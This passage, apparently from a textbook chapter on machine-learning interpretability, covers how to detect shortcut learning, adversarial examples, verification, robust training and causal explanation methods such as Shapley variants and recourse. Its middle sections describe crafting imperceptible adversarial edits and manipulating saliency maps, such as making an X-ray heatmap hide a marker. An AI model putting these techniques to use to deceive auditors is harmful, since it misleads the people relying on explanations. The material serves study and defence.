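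In this case, the test at new hospitals revealed the failure, the maps suggested a cause, and the swap confirmed it. But a test at a new hospital can miss a shortcut that also works there. For example, the networks could recognise a patient's sex at both sets of hospitals, so a shortcut based on sex might work at both and fail elsewhere. Looking at only a few maps can also be misleading. In a 2021 article from the University of Washington's Allen School, Janizek warns that a system may appear to work well on a handful of X-rays, and that problems become clear only over many.

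A simpler check is to hide the part of the input that ought to matter. *All I Hear is Noise* (2026) describes a study in which some COVID-19 classifiers did no worse with the lungs covered, and another in which a classifier detected Alzheimer's disease with nearly 100% accuracy from only the silent parts of recordings. *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning* (2024) found that shortcuts are also widespread in models trained without labels, which matters because developers build many other systems on such models.

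### When nobody knows which shortcut to look for

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, tested whether explanations help people detect a shortcut they don't already know about. They planted a shortcut (a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background) in one class of hand X-rays, knee X-rays or dog photographs. To check whether a model relied on the shortcut, they added it to images that the model had assigned to other classes. They called the model "spurious" if more than 85% of these images switched to the shortcut's class, and "normal" if fewer than 10% switched for every shortcut and class.

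They then compared heatmaps from four gradient-based methods with an ideal map that highlighted only the tag, on a similarity scale where 1 means identical. For hand X-rays with a tag, the spurious model's maps scored 0.65 to 0.81. The normal model's maps still scored 0.46 to 0.61, so a heatmap can highlight the tag even when the model doesn't rely on it. When the images had no tag, the maps didn't usefully indicate the shortcut, and no method reliably revealed the blur even when it was present. Real shortcuts can be just as hard to see. Zhang, Griner and colleagues (2023), in *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts*, point to the contrast and sharpness of X-rays, which depend on the equipment.

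Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model before, whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier. Participants answered on a scale from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). Some received a warning about possible shortcuts. The table shows the median answers.

| Explanation | Normal model, no warning | Spurious model, no warning | Normal model, warning | Spurious model, warning |
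|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV (concepts) | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training examples | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Among people who weren't warned, those who saw explanations were less favorable toward the spurious model than those who saw none, but they didn't reject it. Only the TCAV group rejected the model when warned. TCAV suits this task because it scores the suspected shortcut separately.

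Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, object that these similarity scores are hard to interpret. In their test of the scale, heatmaps of pure noise scored 0.965 against the ideal map. They also argue that explanations can contain information about shortcuts that people can't see. To measure this information, they trained a classifier to tell from a single explanation whether the model relied on a shortcut. For each type of shortcut, they trained 100 models that relied on it and 100 that didn't. They used 70 of each to train the classifier and the other 30 to test it.

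With heatmaps from Integrated Gradients, the classifier was right 72–83% of the time on one set of simple shapes and 99–100% on another, compared with 50% for guessing. On the second set, it was at least 98% accurate even for images that didn't contain the shortcut and belonged to unrelated classes. People see nothing unusual in the heatmaps for those images.

However, the classifier had learned from 140 labeled models, half of which relied on the shortcut it had to detect. Someone who has one model and doesn't know what is wrong with it has no such examples. All these models also came from similar training runs, so the results don't contradict Bilodeau and colleagues' theorem that some attributions can do no better than guessing in the worst case.

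### Conspicuous marks and real shortcuts

More recent tests have given mixed results. In *Feature salience*, Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) question whether the heatmaps in Lapuschkin and colleagues' study showed what the classifier had learned. They trained three groups of networks to tell cats from dogs. The first group's training images had a translucent watermark on 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats. The second group's had it on half of each, so it gave no clue to the answer, and the third group's had no watermarks. The first group's AUC fell from 0.92 to 0.79 on images where the watermark was equally common on cats and dogs, which shows that these networks had used it as a shortcut.

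Clark and colleagues then explained the networks' predictions with five methods, including Integrated Gradients and two versions of LRP. When a test image had a watermark, that area received about twice the average importance in all three groups, even though the third group's training images had no watermarks. The presence of a watermark explained 45–67% of the variation in the area's importance, but whether the watermark had been a real shortcut or merely noise explained only 2–3%. An edge detector, which doesn't use the network, gave similar maps.

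They also reversed the colour code so that dark pixels had high values and bright ones low values. The networks were about as accurate as before, but two of the methods now gave the bright watermark less importance than the same area without it. This is probably because these methods measure contributions relative to an all-zero input, which was black before the reversal and white after it.

The finding about the horse pictures still holds, because Lapuschkin and colleagues confirmed it by cutting out the tag and pasting it elsewhere. The heatmap alone would have been weak evidence. However, Clark and colleagues ignored the signs of the attributions, and those signs might have helped to separate the groups.

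Explanations did better in two other tests. *Benchmarking Time-localized Explanations for Audio Classification Models* (2025) planted coughs as a shortcut in recordings used to train an emotion classifier, and the explanations located the coughs with an AUC of 0.92. A classifier trained on the original recordings also gave a cough some importance, though less than it gave the word "great" in a happy recording. *Hide and Seek* (2026) trained image classifiers with a shortcut at four rates. As the classifiers relied more on the shortcut, the explanation method's scores for real concepts in the images fell. The scores correlated with accuracy on clean images at 0.85 on one dataset and 0.82 on the other. But an auditor with only one classifier wouldn't know what score to expect from one that doesn't rely on a shortcut.

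*Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) reports that sparse autoencoders, which look inside the model, have shown promise when the shortcut is simple but often fail on data unlike the training data.

Another approach is to have a computer propose many possible shortcuts and test each one. Ravuru and Srivastava (2026), in *UNMASK*, applied it to classifiers that judge whether one sentence contradicts another, follows from it, or neither. In the training data, the word "never" goes with contradiction, but this doesn't show that a classifier uses it. Their method has three main steps:

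1. A language model reads training examples without their labels and proposes superficial patterns, each written as a short program that checks whether a text has the pattern.
2. Statistical tests on two separate parts of the data keep only the patterns that predict a label.
3. A language model edits texts to remove a pattern without changing the correct answer, and a second one checks the edits. If the classifier's probability for the associated label falls, the classifier uses the pattern.

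BERT used nine of the ten patterns that reached the last step, but RoBERTa used only six, although both were trained on the same data. RoBERTa didn't rely on patterns associated with contradiction. The method can find only shortcuts that the language model proposes and a short program can detect, so it may miss subtler ones.

Explanations can also help developers remove a shortcut. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (Delzer and Bender, 2026) compared ways of correcting image classifiers when data is scarce and the shortcut is almost always present. Methods based on explanations generally did better than the others, and the most consistent one added counterfactual images to the training data. But many methods require knowing which images contain the shortcut, and SpRAy was poor at identifying them when the features were complex or very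 few images lacked the shortcut. Having so few images without the shortcut also made it hard to tell which correction had worked.

### Estimating the distance to a different decision

For tiny changes, the gradient gives a quick estimate of how far an input is from the decision boundary, where the decision changes:

distance ≈ |f(x) − threshold| / ‖∇f(x)‖

Here ‖∇f(x)‖ is the gradient's length, the square root of the sum of the squared derivatives. The declined applicant (I=3, D=2, Z=1) scores 2 and needs 4, so the margin is 2. With the postcode fixed, the derivatives are 2 for income and −2 for debt, so the gradient's length is √8, or 2.83. This gives a straight-line distance of 2/2.83 = 0.71, or about $7,100, which matches the closest counterfactual of $5,000 more income and $5,000 less debt. The estimate is exact because the formula is linear when the postcode is fixed.

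The effects of tiny changes to many pixels in a photograph can add up. Suppose a network takes 150,000 pixel values between 0 and 1, and the derivative of its score with respect to each value is 0.001 or −0.001. Changing every value by 0.01 in the direction that lowers the score reduces it by about 150,000 × 0.001 × 0.01 = 1.5. That may be enough to flip the decision, although nobody would notice the change to the photograph. Christian Szegedy and colleagues described such altered inputs, called adversarial examples, in image networks in 2013.

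A saliency map usually doesn't reveal this weakness. Software typically rescales the map so that the most important pixel is brightest, which hides the gradient's length. Two networks can have identical maps even if one has a gradient 100 times as long.

The estimate can also be badly wrong, because the gradient describes the model only at the input. For example, the saturated function from earlier, f(x) = 1 − max(0, 1 − x), has a derivative of 0 at x = 2. With a decision threshold of 0.5, the estimated distance is therefore infinite, but the decision changes at x = 0.5, which is 1.5 away. Some supposed defences against adversarial examples mainly made gradients useless to attackers. In 2018 Anish Athalye, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner examined nine recent defences and found that seven relied on this effect. They broke six of those completely and one partially.

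### What formal verification adds

An attacker can take a small step along the gradient, recompute the gradient, and repeat until the decision flips. A successful attack shows that the decision boundary is no farther away than the altered input. A failed attack is inconclusive, as with the privacy attacks described earlier. Formal verification can prove that no input in a chosen region gets a different decision.

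One way to do this is to calculate with ranges instead of single numbers. For the approved applicant (I=4, D=1, Z=0), we can let income and debt each change by up to $5,000 and allow either kind of postcode. Then 2I is at least 7, D is at most 1.5, and Z·D is at most 1.5. The score is at least 7 − 1.5 − 1.5 = 4, so the lender approves everyone in this region, which the gradient at one applicant couldn't have shown.

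For neural networks, the ranges can become too wide to be useful. If x is between 0 and 1, this method puts x − x between −1 and 1, although it is always 0. Exact methods avoid this by working through the combinations of neurons that can be on or off, but the problem is NP-hard, so they can take too long for large networks.

A limit on the gradient throughout the region can also turn the distance estimate into a guarantee. If the gradient's length never exceeds L, no change smaller than the margin divided by L can alter the decision. In flagged postcodes, the lender's gradient always has a length of 2.83, so no change smaller than 0.71 in income and debt can get the declined applicant approved.

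Randomised smoothing works for larger networks. It adds random noise to many copies of an input and returns the most common answer. In 2019 Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Zico Kolter proved that if the noise has a standard deviation of σ and an answer comes up with probability p, no change smaller than

σ × Φ⁻¹(p)

can alter the result, where p is above one half and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the bell curve's cumulative distribution. For σ = 0.5 and p = 99%, this is 1.16. In practice, p is an estimate from a sample, so the guarantee holds only with high confidence, and it covers the smoothed classifier, not the original network.

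All these guarantees cover only the region chosen for verification. A classifier could pass verification for every small change in pixel values and still identify horses by a source tag, because adding or removing the tag is a large change.

### Why robust training makes gradients more readable

The usual way to make a network resist tiny changes is adversarial training. At each step, an attack looks for the most harmful small change to each training example, and the network learns from the altered example. For small changes of size up to ε, the loss on the altered example is approximately

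loss on the original + ε × length of the loss's gradient

so this training penalises long gradients. A network can no longer afford to rely on faint patterns spread over thousands of pixels, because an attack could reverse them. Large shapes and strong edges are safer to use because tiny changes can't erase them. In 2018 Dimitris Tsipras and colleagues found that the gradients of such networks lined up with visible features like edges, while those of ordinary networks looked like noise. The robust networks were also less accurate on unaltered images.

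Geometry suggests another reason. For a linear classifier f(x) = w·x with its boundary at 0, the gradient is w, and the distance from x to the boundary is

|w·x| / ‖w‖ = ‖x‖ × |cos θ|

where θ is the angle between the image and the gradient. For an image of a given length, a larger distance therefore means that the gradient looks more like the image (or its negative). Christian Etmann and colleagues, who made this argument in 2019, found that the relationship was weaker in neural networks.

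The map is clearer because the network changed, not because the explanation is more faithful. A readable map also doesn't prove that a network is robust.

### Changing the explanation but not the decision

An invisible edit can also change an explanation while leaving the prediction almost the same. In 2019 Amirata Ghorbani, Abubakar Abid and James Zou altered photographs in ways that were hard to see and didn't change the network's label, but moved the highlighted areas elsewhere. Ann-Kathrin Dombrowski and colleagues went further that year and chose what the new map would show. In one example, the map spelled out a message that somebody had manipulated the explanation. They searched for an edit δ that minimises

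‖h(x + δ) − target map‖² + γ × ‖g(x + δ) − g(x)‖²

where h is the explanation, g is the network's output, and γ sets how strongly to penalise changes in the output. This worked on six explanation methods, including Integrated Gradients and LRP.

The edits work because of curvature, which is how quickly the gradient changes from one input to the next. If H is the matrix of second derivatives, a small edit δ changes the gradient to approximately

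∇f(x + δ) ≈ ∇f(x) + Hδ

When H is large, an edit can change the gradient a lot and the output very little. For example, the function f(x) = x + sin(1000x)/1000 stays within 0.001 of the line x, but its derivative falls from 2 at x = 0 to 0 at x = 0.00314. Moving the input by that amount would make an important feature look irrelevant while changing the output by only about 0.003. The lender's formula has no curvature when the postcode is fixed, so adjusting income or debt cannot change its gradient.

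Networks built from max functions are flat between their corners, but they have so many corners that a small edit can cross several and change the slope each time. Dombrowski and colleagues made explanations harder to manipulate by rounding the corners. When computing the explanation, they replaced max(0, x) with

log(1 + e^(βx)) / β

A smaller β gives a rounder corner. Averaging explanations over noisy copies of the input, as SmoothGrad does, has a similar effect. In both cases, the explanation describes a smoothed version of the network, and too much smoothing can hide how the original network behaves.

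A manipulated gradient is still the network's true derivative at the edited input, so tests of faithfulness at that input won't expose the edit. The disguises for LIME and SHAP described earlier required a dishonest developer to build a special model, but here anyone who can edit the input can choose the explanation, even if the model was built honestly. For instance, someone could edit an X-ray so that its heatmap highlights the lungs even though the diagnosis depends on a marker. Swapping or covering the marker would still reveal that dependence, because this test measures how a large change to the input affects the output.

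## Using explanations to check causality

Changing a model's inputs shows what would change its output, but not what would happen if somebody changed the corresponding thing in the world. The loan explanations show that a different postcode would raise the applicant's score, but not that moving house would raise their income or make them more likely to repay.

Accurate predictions don't show causation either. *Causal Interpretations of Black-Box Models* (Zhao and Hastie, 2019) gives the example of a teacher who estimates from students' grades how long they studied. The estimates may be good, but raising a student's grade wouldn't change how long the student had studied.

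### Changing an input and changing the world

A causal graph has an arrow from each cause to each of its direct effects. An intervention sets one variable from outside, overriding whatever normally determines it, and its effects follow the arrows. The computer scientist Judea Pearl writes the intervention that sets Z to 0 as do(Z = 0). This differs from observing that Z = 0, because people who already live in unflagged postcodes (Z = 0) may differ from other people in many ways.

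Suppose that living in the flagged postcode itself lowers income by $10,000, perhaps because better-paid jobs are too far away. The graph then has an arrow from postcode to income, as well as arrows from income, debt and postcode to the score. For the declined applicant (I=3, D=2, Z=1), the lender's formula f = 2I − D − Z·D gives:

| | Income, debt, postcode | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Now | 3, 2, 1 | 2 |
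| Changing only the postcode on the form | 3, 2, 0 | 4 |
| Moving to an unflagged postcode | 4, 2, 0 | 6 |

Changing the input raises the score by 2, but moving raises it by 4.

The lender's data could look the same if causation ran the other way, with people on low incomes moving to the flagged postcode for its cheap rents. It could also look the same if a confounder (a common cause), such as poor schooling, both lowered people's incomes and led them to live there. In either case, moving away would leave the applicant's income at $30,000 and raise the score by only 2. The formula is the same in all these cases, so nobody can tell them apart by probing it.

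If the postcode predicts default only because a factory closed, as in the earlier example, moving away raises a former worker's score but not their ability to repay.

### Why asthma seemed to protect pneumonia patients

*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes the best-known example of this problem. A project in the mid-1990s trained models to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that high-risk patients could be admitted to hospital and the others treated as outpatients. Neural networks were the most accurate, with an AUC of 0.86 on one dataset, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression. But a program that learned readable rules found that patients with asthma had a lower risk of dying.

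The pattern in the data was real because hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, which worked so well that they died less often than other pneumonia patients. A hospital that used the rule to decide whom to admit might have sent patients with asthma home, where their risk would have been much higher.

The researchers reasoned that the neural networks must have learned the same pattern. They knew ways to correct that pattern, but they couldn't see what else the networks had got wrong. For example, if pregnant women had also received extra care, a network might have learned that pregnancy lowers risk. They therefore chose logistic regression, even though it was less accurate.

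Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues trained a more accurate readable model on data from the project, covering 14,199 patients. The model adds up one curve per feature and a few interactions between pairs of features. Its AUC was 0.858, slightly higher than a random forest's 0.846. It also gave patients with asthma a lower risk, and did the same for people with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain. They suspect that these patients, too, received earlier or more aggressive care, but say that somebody would have to investigate whether this is the reason.

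The explanation showed that the model gave patients with asthma a lower risk score. It took medical knowledge to recognize that this score was suspicious and that intensive care was the reason for it. None of the model's 46 features recorded whether a patient had received intensive care. Correcting the model also requires outside knowledge. Caruana and colleagues suggest setting the asthma term to zero or redrawing it so that asthma raises the risk. But they can't estimate the size of that increase from the data, because most of the asthma patients had received the extra care.

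Other parts of the model are harder to judge. Its curve for age jumps at 67 and again at 86. Caruana and colleagues suggest that retirement or a change of health insurance might explain the first jump, and that doctors treating patients over 85 differently might explain the second, though the second could also be an artefact of the model. They warn that the curves are based on correlations and could change if somebody added or removed a feature and retrained the model.

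The asthma term needs fixing only if someone will use the model to choose treatments. Caruana (2022), in *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black-Box Models*, considers the original model correct for a health insurer, which wants to know how many patients will die under existing care. Patients with asthma do die less often under that care.

### When a partial dependence curve shows a causal effect

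Sometimes a curve like these does show the effect of a feature on the real outcome. Zhao and Hastie noticed that the formula for partial dependence is the same as Pearl's back-door adjustment, a standard way to estimate causal effects without an experiment:

E[Y | do(X = x)] = average over C of E[Y | X = x, C]

Y is the outcome, X is the feature of interest, and C is a set of other features. Partial dependence puts the model's prediction in place of E[Y | X = x, C] and uses all the other features as C. It therefore estimates the causal effect of X if:

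- The model predicts well, so its output is close to the true average outcome.
- None of the other features is an effect of X.
- The other features block every "back-door path" between X and Y, a route in the causal graph that begins with an arrow into X. Roughly, this means that they account for all the common causes of X and Y.

Test data can show whether the model predicts well. The other two conditions require knowledge of the causal graph. If postcode affects income, for example, partial dependence on postcode gives the wrong total effect on the lender's score. With an average debt of $20,000, the curve falls by 2 points between unflagged and flagged postcodes, but moving people into a flagged postcode would lower their scores by 4 points on average. *Causal Dependence Plots* proposes a "total dependence plot", which would show the 4-point drop because it lets the other features respond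 to the change in postcode. Drawing one requires a model of how postcode affects income.

The total effect and the direct effect can have opposite signs. In the Boston housing data, suburbs farther from the city's employment centres had higher prices. Zhao and Hastie treat this as the total effect of distance, since the other features are unlikely to determine where a suburb is. But when they varied only the distance, a random forest's predicted prices fell as distance increased, mainly very close to the centres. People may pay more to live near work, but crime is often higher there, which may lower prices.

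They also used partial dependence to estimate how air pollution affects prices. The curves were roughly flat until pollution was high, then dropped. To read the drop as causal, they had to assume that pollution doesn't affect any of the other features and that the data include enough features to block every back-door path. They concede that an unmeasured common cause could explain the drop, and recommend using such curves to suggest hypotheses for a more careful study, not to replace a randomised trial.

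### The dispute over missing features

Researchers who use Shapley values disagree about similar causal questions. Lundberg and Lee based SHAP's theory on conditional draws, which fill in missing features with values that are plausible given the known ones, but their software approximated these with independent draws.

Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019) argue in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* that independent draws are correct after all. They distinguish a person's real features from the values entered into the model. Entering a different postcode doesn't change the applicant's income, so intervening on one input leaves the others unchanged. The only causal knowledge this requires is that a model's inputs determine its output. Conditional draws can assign importance to an input the model doesn't use, as they did with the telephone area code.

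They also tested both methods on linear models, and independent draws came closer to the correct attributions. But they defined the correct attribution as a feature's weight times its distance from the average, which already leaves out links between features. The test therefore can't persuade someone who thinks those links should count.

Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, reply that the choice depends on the purpose. They tested two cases:

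- **Loans.** They trained a model to predict default on loans from an online lending site. For each applicant, they replaced up to ten features with the average value, starting with the highest-ranked. The predicted risk fell much further when the ranking came from independent draws.
- **Genes.** They took real measurements of 1,000 genes in leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of them. They then fitted a model that tends to pick one gene from each correlated group. Conditional draws found more of the 40 genes, because they spread credit to correlated genes that the model had left out.

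The loan test measures what happens when somebody edits the form, but doesn't account for how a real change to one feature would affect the others. The gene test is about causes in the world, but it was a favourable case because the researchers had built the response from the genes. In real data, a gene can be correlated with the response without affecting it, and using conditional draws could assign importance to that gene too.

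An explanation that gives credit to features the model does not use can still be useful. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* describes a debate over this "indirect influence", which some researchers welcome and others find paradoxical. Chen and colleagues suggest that it can help detect a model that depends on a sensitive feature through proxies.

### Shapley values that follow causal links

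Heskes, Claassen and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Shapley Values*, use interventions on the real features instead of the model's inputs. When they set a feature, any missing features that it affects change too. The value of a set of features S is

v(S) = E[f(X) | do(X_S = x_S)]

where x_S are the values of those features in the input being explained. The rest of the Shapley formula stays the same.

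In the loan example, we again start from the approved applicant (I=4, D=1, Z=0) and assume that a flagged postcode lowers income by $10,000. Setting the postcode first now lowers the score from 7 to 4 instead of 6, because income also falls.

*Asymmetric Shapley values* (Frye, Rowat and Feige, 2019) proposes averaging only over feature orders in which known causes come before their effects, and filling in missing features with conditional draws. In the loan example, postcode must therefore come before income.

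| Method | Income | Debt | Postcode | What the user must know about the world |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, changing only the inputs | −2 | −1.5 | −1.5 | Nothing |
| Causal | −1 | −1.5 | −2.5 | Which features come before which, and where hidden common causes link features |
| Asymmetric | 0 | −1.67 | −3.33 | Which features come before which, at least in part |

All three rows add up to −5. The postcode's causal value of −2.5 is the sum of a direct effect of −1.5 and an indirect effect, through income, of −1. Income's asymmetric value is 0 because the applicant's income is exactly what we would expect from the postcode.

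If a common cause explained the link between postcode and income, the causal values would return to −2, −1.5 and −1.5. The attributions would change even though the model and data had not. Anyone who publishes causal Shapley values therefore needs to include the assumed graph.

Heskes and colleagues use a model of bicycle rentals in Washington, D.C., to show what extra causal knowledge can add. The model predicted about 6,100 rentals for a day in October 2012 and 6,200 for one in December, both at about 13°C. Ordinary Shapley values explained the two predictions almost identically, by temperature, although 13°C is cool for October and warm for December. When the researchers specified that season affects weather, causal Shapley values attributed the predictions to both season and temperature, and the explanations for the two days differed. Asymmetric Shapley values attributed the predictions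 mostly to season.

Frye and colleagues tried their method on a neural network that used census data to predict whether people earned more than $50,000. They supplied only one piece of causal knowledge, that age, sex, native country and race come before the other eight features, such as education and marital status. Sex had a fairly small ordinary Shapley value but the largest asymmetric one, because it helps to predict marital status, occupation and working hours. An auditor who saw only the ordinary values could have missed this indirect influence.

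A partial order is much easier to supply than a complete graph. *Causal Machine Learning* (2022), a survey, notes that users can start with a single known cause. But Heskes and colleagues object that asymmetric values with conditional draws can't distinguish an effect from a hidden common cause. Asymmetric values can also be unstable. Suppose a model outputs 1 when exactly one of two independent yes-or-no features is on. For an output of 1, each feature gets 1/4. If the user adds a zero-strength causal arrow between the features, the asymmetric values jump to 0 and 1/2, even though the model and data haven't changed.

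*shapr* (2025), a package for R and Python, makes both methods easy to run, but users have to specify the causal order themselves and, for causal Shapley values, which groups of features have hidden common causes.

### Advice that follows causal links

A counterfactual explanation can be correct about the model and still give wrong advice, because applicants who act on it are intervening in the world. Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera (2020), in *Algorithmic Recourse*, give the example of somebody who earns $75,000 and has $25,000 in the bank. The bank approves a loan if salary plus five times the balance reaches $225,000. The closest counterfactuals are a salary of $100,000 or a balance of $30,000. But if people save 30% of their salary, a raise to $85,000 is enough, because it also adds $3,000 to the balance and 85,000 + 5 × 28,000 = 225,000. The raise in the counterfactual is therefore two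 and a half times as large as necessary.

In other cases, the advice fails. The declined applicant in the loan example could get approved by earning $10,000 more. But if the better-paid job requires a car and the applicant borrows $10,000 to buy one, the score is 2 × 4 − 3 − 3 = 2, the same as before.

Karimi and colleagues prove that changing only the features named in a counterfactual is generally guaranteed to produce the promised result only if those features don't affect any others. They propose searching for the cheapest set of actions instead of the smallest change in features. For each possible set, the method:

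1. Works out the person's unobserved circumstances from their data. If income is u − Z, where u is what the applicant would earn in an unflagged postcode, then I = 3 and Z = 1 give u = 4.
2. Sets the features that the person would act on, such as Z = 0.
3. Recalculates everything those features affect. Here income becomes 4 and the score becomes 6.

This method requires far more causal knowledge than the Shapley methods do. The user needs every equation that links the features, there must be no hidden common causes, and the equations must still hold when the person acts. If the income gap in the lender's data came from cheap rents, the method would predict a score of 6 for the applicant, who would actually get 4. A score of 4 is enough for approval, but someone who owed slightly more would move house and still be declined.

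Karimi and colleagues look for actions that change the model's decision, whether or not those actions make people more likely to repay. So even advice that works for the applicant may not help the lender.

### Tests with known effects

These methods are hard to check on real data because nobody knows the true effects. Images and text add another difficulty, since people want to know the effect of a concept, such as a disease or a job candidate's experience, and not of a single pixel or word. *Explaining the Behavior of Black-Box Prediction Algorithms with Causal Learning* points out that many causal explanation methods assume that no unmeasured cause affects both the features and the predictions, an assumption that fails for such concepts. For example, a hospital may affect both which diseases appear in its X-rays and which markers its staff use. If the model relies on the markers, a disease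 can seem to affect the prediction when it doesn't.

*CEBaB* (2022) avoids this problem by using pairs of texts. People rewrote restaurant reviews to change one concept, and the concept's effect is the difference between a model's outputs for the two versions. Many popular explanation methods estimated these effects badly, and often did no better than a simple method that compares reviews with matching concepts. Toker, Calderon and colleagues (2026), in *LIBERTy*, note that the reviews are short and cover only four concepts, and that a person's rewrite only approximates what the review would have been if the concept had really been different.

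Toker and colleagues therefore built three artificial datasets in which they know all the causes. The datasets are about diagnosing diseases, screening CVs and predicting workplace violence. For each, they wrote a causal graph and equations for the concepts. A language model then turned each set of concepts into a text, using a description of the author and a template based on real writing. To find the effect of a concept, they changed it, recalculated the concepts that depend on it, and had the language model write the text again with everything else fixed. The language model runs without randomness, so the difference between the explained model's outputs for the two texts is the concept's exact effect in that artificial setting.

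They measured how close each explanation came to the true effects and how often it correctly ranked the effects of two changes. The ranking test suits methods such as SHAP, whose scores may be on a different scale from the effects. Across five models, the best methods overall compared each text with similar texts in which the concept was different, using the internal values of a model trained on the same dataset to judge similarity. Even these methods left substantial room for improvement.

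Because the graph also determines the correct answers, Toker and colleagues could check whether a concept affected the models' predictions as strongly as it affected the true outcome. Models trained on the datasets could track the true effects. Some general-purpose language models, including GPT-4o, barely responded to demographic concepts such as race, probably because their developers had trained them not to. Such a model fails the causality test when race affects the simulated outcome, although an employer screening CVs may want a model to behave this way.
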